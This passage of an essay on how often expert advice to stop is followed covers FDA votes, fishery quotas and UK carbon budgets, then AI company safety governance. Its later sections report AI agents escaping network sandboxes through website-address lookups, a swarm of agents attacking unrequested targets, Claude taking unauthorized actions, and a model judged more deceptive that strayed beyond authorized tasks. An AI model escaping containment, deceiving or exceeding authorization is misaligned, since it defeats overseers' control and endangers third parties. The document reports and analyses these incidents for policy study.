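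Early advice is also easy to postpone. Sana Zakaria, who works on emerging technology at RAND Europe, told Ireland that many people in the discussions feel it is too early to act, and asked what signs would show that it no longer was. The warning might also interest governments in mirror life as a weapon. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* therefore recommends working with China from the start and avoiding statements that could set off a competition. Compliance would be difficult to check, and participants in a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) were still asking which tools could detect a mirror organism.

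One proposal would allow companies that make DNA to order to keep selling short pieces of mirror DNA, but forbid them by law to sell anything close to a whole genome. Such a rule could stop a privately funded laboratory or a lone scientist, whom a funding ban would miss. It would work only while few people could make long mirror DNA themselves, and only if every country with a capable supplier adopted it.

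## How often advice to say no is followed: drugs, fisheries and carbon budgets

Drug regulators and fisheries ministers get expert advice many times a year, usually on the same kind of question, while most weapons and risky experiments came up for decision only once or twice. Researchers can therefore compare how often these officials follow advice to say yes and advice to say no, without relying on the famous cases. They can't tell from the counts what officials would have done without the advice, and the counts leave out the questions that officials chose not to ask.

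### Votes on new drugs

Companies need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. For some drugs, the agency first convenes an advisory committee made up mostly of outside experts. The committee discusses the evidence in public and usually votes, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted on drugs or medical devices. The FDA went against the vote 22 percent of the time, and in three-quarters of these disagreements it was more restrictive than its advisers. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the FDA was more restrictive after 23 percent of favorable votes and less restrictive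 after 19 percent of unfavorable ones. The agency therefore followed a no about as often as a yes, and most disagreements were in the restrictive direction largely because committees voted yes far more often.

The FDA was less restrictive than its advisers in 21 cases. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that 12 of these concerned safety actions, such as adding a warning to a product already on the market or withdrawing it. The other nine were approvals of a new product or a new use. The study, by Zhang and colleagues, included just 27 meetings on safety actions, and the FDA departed from the advice after 13 of them. Advisers may therefore find it harder to get a product restricted once companies sell it than to keep it off the market. But the study counted a safety action as refused if the FDA had not taken it within a year, so in some of these cases the FDA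 may only have been slow to act.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, followed decisions for longer. They looked at 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA eventually took the advisers' side on 23 of 26 safety actions. At 219 of the meetings, a committee voted on whether to approve a new drug, with 149 committees in favor, 66 against and four tied.

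| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA had followed it after one year | FDA had followed it by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes because a committee later voted again on the same drug. One year after the vote, the FDA had followed negative votes about as often as positive ones. The last column seems to show the FDA giving much less weight to a no than a yes because a refusal is rarely final. A company can run another trial and apply again, and each late approval counts as agreement with an earlier yes or disagreement with an earlier no. At least 12 of the 20 approvals that followed a negative vote came more than a year after it. When the FDA approved a drug, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

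A vote against approval is a judgment about the evidence at the time, so the FDA does not overrule its advisers if it approves the drug after a better trial. Committees voted against six drugs and then for them at a second meeting. Usually the FDA did not ask the committee again, so nobody knows whether the advisers would have changed their minds. The FDA overruled at most a third of the negative votes, and perhaps only about an eighth. In most cases, a negative vote delayed the drug by a year or more, which may be all the committee wanted.

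In three cases the advisers voted to wait for the results of a trial. The FDA waited once, for a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, and approved the other two drugs early. One was selinexor, a blood cancer drug, which it approved even though the advisers had voted 8 to 5 to wait. Several doctors criticized the decision because the drug was highly toxic and the evidence was weak. But MedCity News reported that the FDA had seen confidential early data from the trial the committee wanted to wait for. A decision-maker who knows something the advisers don't has a good reason to overrule them, although outsiders can't check it until the data are public.

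Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to go against a committee when its members were divided. Media coverage, the advisers' conflicts of interest and statements from the public made no measurable difference. Advisers who want their advice followed therefore have some reason to settle their differences first, though Oppenheimer's committee agreed on its main recommendation in 1949 and was still overruled.

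It is much harder to tell how much the votes influence the FDA. The agency's own reviewers study the same data and may reach the same conclusion independently. Daval and colleagues also raise the possibility that the FDA arranges committees to favor the decision it wants. About half of the participants are temporary members whom the FDA adds for a particular meeting, so comparing their votes with those of permanent members offers a weak test of this. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that the temporary members' majority matched the FDA's decision after 87.5 percent of 88 meetings, compared with 80.7 percent for the permanent members. This difference could easily be due to chance.

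The FDA also decides whether to consult a committee. Meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that a committee had reviewed fell from 59 percent to 6 percent in about a decade, according to *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022). In 2023, Robert Califf, who then ran the FDA, defended asking for fewer votes. In remarks quoted by Worst Pills, Best Pills, he argued that the committees exist to give advice, "not to produce gladiator votes", and that full-time civil servants should decide on approvals. He had a point, since the civil servants read the whole file and answer for the result. But an agency that chooses when to ask for advice can avoid being told no and still appear to have an excellent record of following advice.

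### Catch limits in Europe and the United States

Some fisheries officials may set catch limits above what scientists advise and others may not, which allows a comparison. In the European Union, ministers from the member states agree on catch limits every year. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises them on most Atlantic and Baltic stocks. Under the rules, as the Council of the European Union restated them for 2026, ministers must use the best available scientific advice but also consider regional differences and stakeholders' opinions, which gives them room to exceed the scientists' figure.

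In 2006, the US Congress amended the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the country's main fisheries law, to bar regional councils from setting catch limits above the level their scientific committees advise. The caps took effect in 2010 for the stocks under the heaviest pressure and in 2011 for most others.

European ministers have often set catch limits above scientific advice. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues reported in the journal *Marine Policy* in 2016 that the EU's limits exceeded the advice by an average of about 20 percent a year between 2001 and 2015. Ministers now stay much closer to the advice on stocks that the EU manages alone. The European Commission (2025) announced that they had set 81 percent of the 2026 limits in the Atlantic and the Skagerrak-Kattegat in line with advice on maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can support indefinitely.

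Limits that several governments negotiate follow the advice less often. Gilmour and Bell (2026), in *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, checked 79 limits for 2026 that Britain had negotiated with the EU and other neighbors. Only 31 (39 percent) were in line with the advice, 46 were not, and two could not be scored. The number in line had risen from 27 in 2020 to 36 in 2024. Their test is stricter than the Commission's in one respect, because some limits fail when fleets have repeatedly caught more than the scientists advised, even if the limit itself is low enough. The difference between 81 and 39 percent therefore exaggerates the effect of negotiating.

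Gilmour and Bell also compared limits by the quality of the evidence. Negotiators followed the advice for 28 of the 59 limits with full advice on sustainable yield, but for only three of the 20 where scientists had less data and gave precautionary advice. This is discouraging for advisers on AI, who will usually have to argue from incomplete data.

Ministers sometimes have a practical reason to exceed the advice. When ICES recommends catching none of a depleted stock, boats fishing for healthy ones will still catch some by accident. A limit of zero would force those boats to stop fishing, so the EU and Britain set small limits for accidental catches, according to WeAreAquaculture's *European fisheries ministers strike deal on 2026 catch limits*. Ministers can also be more cautious than the scientists. In October 2026, EU ministers raised the 2027 limit for central Baltic herring by 71 percent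 but kept it below the recommended level, as The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026) reported.

American stocks are in better condition than European ones, which may seem to show that the binding cap works. According to the European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026), the share of assessed stocks in and around EU Atlantic waters that were being fished too heavily fell from 67.5 percent in 2003 to 31 percent in 2024. It also gives 20 percent for 2023, so the recent figures are not very stable. In the United States, the share of stocks being fished too heavily fell from about 17 percent in 2007 to about 6 percent in 2023, by the federal fisheries agency's count.

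But the United States was already far ahead in 2007, three years before the first caps took effect, so most of the difference must have other causes. One is probably a 1996 amendment that required councils to end overfishing and rebuild depleted stocks, usually within ten years. Another is that the United States has most of its stocks to itself, while the EU shares many with its neighbors. The EU also more than halved its share of overfished stocks without a binding cap, and the total weight of spawning fish there rose by about 37 percent between 2003 and 2022. The Commission credits restrictions on fishing, better monitoring and limits closer to the advice.

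Some stocks fail to recover under either system. The Commission found no significant recovery in the Baltic, which it blames partly on poor environmental conditions. *Why Europe’s Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025), by researchers at the German institute GEOMAR, blames management more. It argues that quotas regularly exceed the advice and that the advice itself rests on overestimates of how many fish there are, and it calls for a body independent of national interests to set quotas. But a binding cap would not correct an overestimate. In the Gulf of Maine, the cap applied to cod, but earlier assessments had been too optimistic and the water was warming fast. By 2014 scientists put the spawning stock at 3 or 4 percent of its target.

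American officials have also found ways around the limits. In 2017 the Commerce Department extended the recreational season for red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico from three days to 42, while acknowledging that anglers would catch more than the limit allowed. Councils appoint their own scientific committees, so a council that dislikes a low cap can try to get a higher one by choosing different scientists. The cap does prevent officials from openly adding 20 percent to the scientists' figure, which is an improvement. The cap probably explains part of the fall in American overfishing since 2010, but much less of the difference between the United States and Europe.

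### Mackerel and the problem of shares

Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic migrate through the waters of several countries, so no government can protect the stock alone. ICES advised a total catch of just over 174,000 tonnes for 2026 (Jonassen, 2026, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). World Fishing reported that EU ministers finished their annual talks in December 2025 without an agreed total for mackerel, which the Commission called regrettable. Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands then made their own deal.

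The mackerel total for 2026 was about 300,000 tonnes, roughly 72 percent above the advice. The tonnage is calculated from The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026), which reports that Russia's self-set quota of 67,548 tonnes was 22.5 percent of the total. In August the countries that regulate fishing in the area's international waters capped Russian catches there at 1,495 tonnes. They also banned their own vessels from refueling, or taking fish from, boats that carry more Russian mackerel than the cap allows. Advisers rarely have such means of punishing those who bypass their advice.

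In September 2026, ICES more than doubled its recommended mackerel catch, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l’Atlantique* (2026) describes the same advice as an 11 percent cut in catches. Both can be right only if fleets were on course to catch nearly 400,000 tonnes in 2026, more than twice what the scientists had recommended and about a third more than the agreed total. Countries outside the deal, or unhappy with their share, can set quotas that bring the combined figure above the agreed total.

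In *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026), Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, says the improved outlook "vindicates" the governments that set the higher total. He points out that they also considered the social and economic effects. The new assessment suggests that the old advice was more cautious than it needed to be, and following it would have cost fishing communities a great deal. But one year's quota can't have contributed much to the improvement, and the stock might be larger still if fleets had caught less. ICES still considers the stock overfished, and Gatt accepts that it has some way to go before it can support the maximum sustainable yield.

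The governments could exceed the advice without doubting the science. Each could accept the recommended total and still want a larger share of it, and a country that cut its own catch would have left more fish for the others. Gatt wants an agreement that includes every coastal state, and some of the industry's customers in effect want the same. *Retailers Warn Europe’s Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing* (Sturgeon, 2026) reported that European supermarkets were pressing for a long-term solution in October. Mackerel fishing is the closest of these routine settings to a race, and it has the worst record of following advice.

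### Britain's carbon budgets

The UK government seems to have set all seven of its carbon budgets since 2009 at the level the Climate Change Committee recommended, so ministers have never had to justify a different level under the comply-or-explain rule. They came close in 2011, when the Treasury and the business department resisted the fourth budget. The government adopted it but promised a review, which left the budget unchanged in 2014.

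The seventh budget limits emissions from 2038 to 2042 to 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 87 percent below the 1990 level. In a statement to the Commons, the minister said that the government had agreed to the level the committee advised (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 2nd June 2026*, 2026). MPs approved the budget on June 24 by 238 votes to 94 (CIBSE Journal, *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*).

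On the same day, the Climate Change Committee laid its annual report, *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), before Parliament. The government has promised under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by 68 percent from the 1990 level by 2030. Carbon Brief reports the committee's finding that the government has no plan for 17 percent of the cuts this requires. The Institution of Civil Engineers adds that only 58 percent of the cuts have plans that are credible or low-risk. The campaign group Zero Hour, in *A Breakdown of the 2026 Climate Change Committee’s Emissions Report*, puts the share with credible plans at 44 percent and calculates that the government's plan would cut emissions by 65 percent.

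Adopting a target is much easier than meeting it. The ministers who accepted a limit for 2038 will almost certainly have left office by then, whereas a minister who tells people to replace their boilers faces complaints immediately. Britain met its first three budgets, covering 2008 to 2022. Westminster Brief's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* reports that a minister told the House of Lords that Britain had met its budgets so far through domestic cuts alone, without buying credits from abroad. Coal power station closures were a large part of the reason Britain met them, but the 2008 recession also helped, so the result was not entirely due to the committee.

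The law puts some pressure on ministers to act. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful. Both times it ordered the government to produce better ones, though a court can't ensure that a new plan will work.

The committee's perfect record may owe as much to political agreement as to the comply-or-explain rule. Only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008. The sixth budget passed in 2021 without a full Commons debate, as ECIU's *Analysis* notes. That agreement has ended. The Conservatives and Reform UK opposed the seventh budget, according to Holder (2026), in *'A decisive moment'*. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, had promised to repeal the Act if her party won a majority. Ward (2025) disputes her claims about the Act in detail in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack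 on Climate Change Act*.

UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a proposal to repeal the Act, which Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, was due to put to the Commons on September 2, 2026. Such motions rarely become law, but no Parliament can bind its successors, so a future government with a majority could repeal the Act through ordinary legislation. Repeal could remove the committee, its budgets and the duty to explain together. Comply-or-explain gives little protection against a government that won an election on a promise to reject the committee's advice.

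### Why a race is harder

The FDA's 88 percent is not a good estimate of the chance that a government or company would follow advice not to build the next AI model. A drug stays off the American market until the FDA approves it, so the agency can follow a negative vote by doing nothing, whereas most AI developers can go ahead unless somebody stops them. The FDA's refusal also applies to the only company asking to sell that drug, and if another country approves it, Americans lose a treatment but are in no danger from their rivals.

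A wrong refusal is also usually easier to correct in these fields than in AI. A median wait of 700 days is bad for patients who needed the drug, but the company can still sell it afterwards. A government that fears a rival will gain a decisive lead in AI would consider a wait that long extremely dangerous. Countries that overfish mackerel also compete, but the winner gets more fish that year, not lasting power over the others. People can also check how often ICES and the FDA's committees were right, whereas a panel on a new capability tier would have no such record.

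Most of these differences make advice harder to follow in a race, but one makes it easier. If a new model could cause a catastrophe, its developer has much more to lose by ignoring a correct warning than a fisheries minister does. We cannot infer from counts of routine decisions how a leader would weigh that danger against the fear of falling behind.

### Replacing the advisers

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends who should get which vaccines. The committee's recommendations had unusual force because once the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopted one, federal law required most private insurers to cover the vaccine. A program that supplies free vaccines to about half of American children also relied on the committee's votes.

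Kennedy had already bypassed the committee two weeks earlier, when he withdrew the advice that healthy children and pregnant women get COVID-19 vaccines. He justified the dismissals by accusing the members of conflicts of interest. He also complained that the previous administration had appointed all of them, so President Trump could not have chosen a majority until 2028. Overlapping terms exist to prevent such sudden turnover, although an elected government can reasonably want advisers it trusts.

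He named eight new members two days later, several of them critics of COVID-19 vaccines or of the government's pandemic response. In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby, and to leave the choice to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative for the virus.

The old committee's legal powers may have made its members more vulnerable. An official can ignore advice that has no legal effect, but has a stronger motive to replace people whose votes decide what insurers must pay for. If an AI panel could set a binding cap, its members would need protection as well as its recommendations. Routine advice is useful to study because researchers can count how often it is followed, but replacing advisers distorts that count. If a health secretary appoints people who share his views and then does what they recommend, a researcher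 who compares votes with decisions will record that the secretary followed the advice.

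## Safety advice inside companies

A company can usually dissolve its advisory board at any time, because no law requires it to have one. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and disbanded it just over a week later, after employees objected to one of its members. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board for about four years before most of its members resigned.

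Axon's AI ethics board had some influence at first. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), Axon kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool for collecting social media data. In spring 2022 the board considered a small pilot of a Taser-armed drone, which police would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun, and voted 8 to 4 against it. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need. They had also begun work on a public report.

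On June 2, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station Taser-armed drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras streaming live video. The board had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance, and its members had pleaded with the company to pull back. The board had 13 members, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). Nine of them resigned on June 6, and Axon paused the project.

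Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had said a few days earlier that he was going ahead because the drone might save lives, and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He was right about the debate to the extent that announcing the drone early let people object before Axon had built it. The public backlash probably stopped him, after the private vote clearly had not. But members can resign only once, and doing so ended their influence over what Axon did next.

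In 2023 Axon bought a military drone maker, as The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, which Axon's ethics board had advised against in 2019.

One of the nine who resigned, Miles Brundage, worked on AI policy at OpenAI and later led a team there that advised on how ready the company and the world were for much more capable AI. When he left in October 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team.

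### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI's main internal advisers are the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior employees. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, they review test results and advise whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also treats outside experts' input separately from responsibility for managing risk.

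The board committee has formal power to require safeguards, including halting a release. Delaware's attorney general made this a condition of allowing OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. But the condition concerns releases, and OpenAI's worst incidents of 2026 happened while it was training and testing unreleased models.

OpenAI can also change the rules its advisers apply. The 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI says it now wants stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training.

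OpenAI has also reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team, which tested models for dangerous capabilities. It may have moved the work elsewhere in the company, but the precedent is worrying. In 2024 OpenAI broke up the team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, after co-leader Jan Leike resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

At Google DeepMind, executives both give safety advice and make the decisions. Under its February 2025 safety framework, the plan for handling a dangerous capability went to internal councils for approval. A co-founder of the company led one council, and the chief operating officer co-chaired another. Councils that have to approve a plan have more power than a group that only comments on it, but their members help run a business that needs to release the model. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google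 for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended those talks in 2021.

Anthropic gives outsiders more formal power. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. Fortune reported in October 2026, based on Anthropic's filing to go public, that the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters through a single share held through their own company. They lose this control once fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, although its terms can change.

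The trustees could therefore choose directors who would replace Amodei, but they do not vote on training runs. The 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework left that decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who had to tell the board and the Trust before going ahead. The Trust may also ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and should do so next time. The trustees may have been satisfied with the report, but it is hard to count a power they have not used as a safeguard.

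### What the companies stopped in 2026

| Restraint | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | The attack on Hugging Face, then evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run was still on hold on August 18 |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorized actions by Claude | Some training, and work on new product features | Several weeks |
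| OpenAI, September | An agent got past network restrictions | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | A release planned for October | Shelved; OpenAI released a successor in November |
| Anthropic, next model | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pre-training | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Concern about AI speeding up its own development | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model |

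As far as outsiders can tell, the companies' own leaders made all of these decisions. OpenAI presented its summer slowdown as the company's choice and did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running its frontier models on research tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each task before letting it resume.

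OpenAI also gave its staff a limited power to stop work. If an automated monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This power covers a single task, not a whole new capability tier, but it makes pausing the default, so staff don't have to persuade the chief executive first.

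The August measures failed about a month after OpenAI announced them. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) described how an agent that should have had no internet access reached a public chatbot on September 20 through the system that looks up website addresses. OpenAI halted training again until it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own defenses to look for other gaps. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, described new offline environments for this work. The company's strongest models had found further ways out when it used them to test these environments.

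OpenAI sensibly made the September halt depend on conditions rather than a date. But it also judged whether it had met those conditions, and it had evidently been wrong about its defenses in August. An outside adviser with the power to inspect the fix might have prolonged the first halt.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks most like a case of safety staff blocking a release, though OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. These faults are dangerous, but they would also make the model a worse product. Customers had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

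Anthropic's summer pauses gave it time to add live monitoring and strengthen the closed environments where it tests models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, put pre-training researchers on safeguards, and set security criteria for each reassigned team to meet.

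The November delay went further because it postponed the next model itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The company mainly wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety projects. Their absence from those teams could slow Anthropic down for longer than the six-week delay.

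The 14-day wait is much weaker. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and the wait applies only to research on making later models more capable. It also starts only after training, which could be too late if staff already use the model during development, as they did with Mythos. Lotz reported that Amodei regards it as a small first step toward a speed limit.

Companies often delay models for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2025 Meta postponed its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough, according to the Wall Street Journal. The Financial Times reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had delayed a model after trouble training it on Huawei's chips. Outsiders mostly learn the reason for a delay from the company or from leaks, and a company with a disappointing model has an incentive to call the delay a safety measure. The reassigned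 staff and the published incidents make it less likely that this happened in the 2026 pauses, but they do not rule it out.

Some employees wanted more restraint than their companies adopted. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that in late November many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. These anonymous sources may not be typical of the staff, since worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. But if the account is even roughly right, the six-week delay fell well short of what some of Anthropic's own experts were advising.

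The staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, but Anthropic told Mills that this does not make a model safe.

### What the leaders said they wanted

In September 2026, leading figures at both companies publicly endorsed slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

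Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that current models are good subjects for study, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer to people who ask what a pause is for. It also means that an adviser who recommends a halt should say how researchers should use the time.

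His plan had three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, then democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so in September he was not recommending restraint on the next tier.

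OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for slowdowns that month, according to Outlook Business's *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*. He thought the companies could not deal with the risks alone, and needed common standards and more cooperation with governments. OpenAI had just introduced GPT-6 Astra, which its own safety assessment described as significantly better at hacking. The company had delayed Astra's release in August, so the delay lasted only weeks.

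OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

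Each threshold would in effect mark a capability tier. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wanted to measure progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Anyone could compare models by perplexity, but it might miss gains from post-training, which can make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text.

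Altman and Brockman thought the first threshold should depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. They did not say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it, so their proposal did not bind OpenAI.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer. Amodei wanted them to report incidents, check that companies follow their safety commitments, and help assess both the finished models and how companies train them. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

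In October, Anthropic began giving this access to METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The company had already promised independent assessment in Amodei's essay and in a White House accord that several AI companies signed.

Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, where they have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, responded that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

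METR published its first findings from this access on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers thought much of the speedup came from AI itself, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). These findings were useful to anyone deciding how urgent a slowdown was, and outsiders could not have reached them from released models alone.

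METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and a fuller report might have sped up the race. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers when they depended on redacted evidence, but readers had to take much of the assessment on trust. The evidence was also ambiguous, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret it.

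Critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argued that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research center where it worked also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

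Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company, which addresses the most obvious conflict of interest but not friendships. Accenture has a different problem because it has been Anthropic's business partner since 2025 and helps large companies adopt Claude.

Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, who works for a government that can order the bank to change what it does. METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic can end its access. But METR can be useful without the power to stop a training run. If Anthropic secretly resumed pre-training before January, six people with access to its internal tools would have a fair chance of noticing, and a rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know that. The arrangement would be more useful to rivals if every frontier developer had evaluators who could report a broken promise without asking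 the company first.

### Whether anyone stopped an unwilling executive

There is no public example from 2026 of a company's advisers, trustees or directors imposing a halt on a chief executive who wanted to continue. This is only limited evidence that they lacked influence, because they may have won arguments in private, and a chief executive who expects to lose an argument may give way early and announce the decision as his own. For example, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Altman wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra before it was shelved.

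The best-known attempt to overrule an AI executive was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because it thought he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had full legal authority to do this, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A board that tried to stop a particular model would face the same threat, though that was not what OpenAI's directors were trying to do.

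Anthropic's trustees might have the same difficulty. They choose most of the directors, but an AI company depends on a few hundred researchers whom its competitors would gladly hire. If the staff agreed with the chief executive, the trustees could win the vote, but the researchers might leave. The trustees might not need a vote if the staff agreed with them. The 2023 episode suggests that ignoring employees is riskier for executives than ignoring anyone else in these companies.

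In his November essay, Amodei described asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. Once a few candidates have done so, he wrote, other companies usually become much more interested in those practices. This gives worried researchers some leverage, but it works best for practices that are easy to copy, since a rival can appoint evaluators much more easily than it can give up a model.

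### Whether restraint serves the leader

Some observers think the companies call for restraint because it suits them. A company that describes its technology as almost too powerful to build is also advertising it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that a June report from Anthropic, which warned about AI improving itself and called for a slowdown or temporary pause, appeared days after the company reportedly filed to go public.

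Amodei's September essay gives this view some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader stays ahead. OpenAI's thresholds could let the others catch up, because the leader would reach the limit first and have to wait. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would therefore prefer coordinated pacing to fixed thresholds.

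The leader may also be able to absorb a short delay. If Anthropic really has doubled its pace, it could stop all progress for six weeks of the year and still do as much in the other 46 as it would have done in 92 at its old pace. This calculation is rough, because METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks and a delay in pre-training does not stop other research. But it suggests that Anthropic could delay its next model and still improve its models much faster than it did a year earlier.

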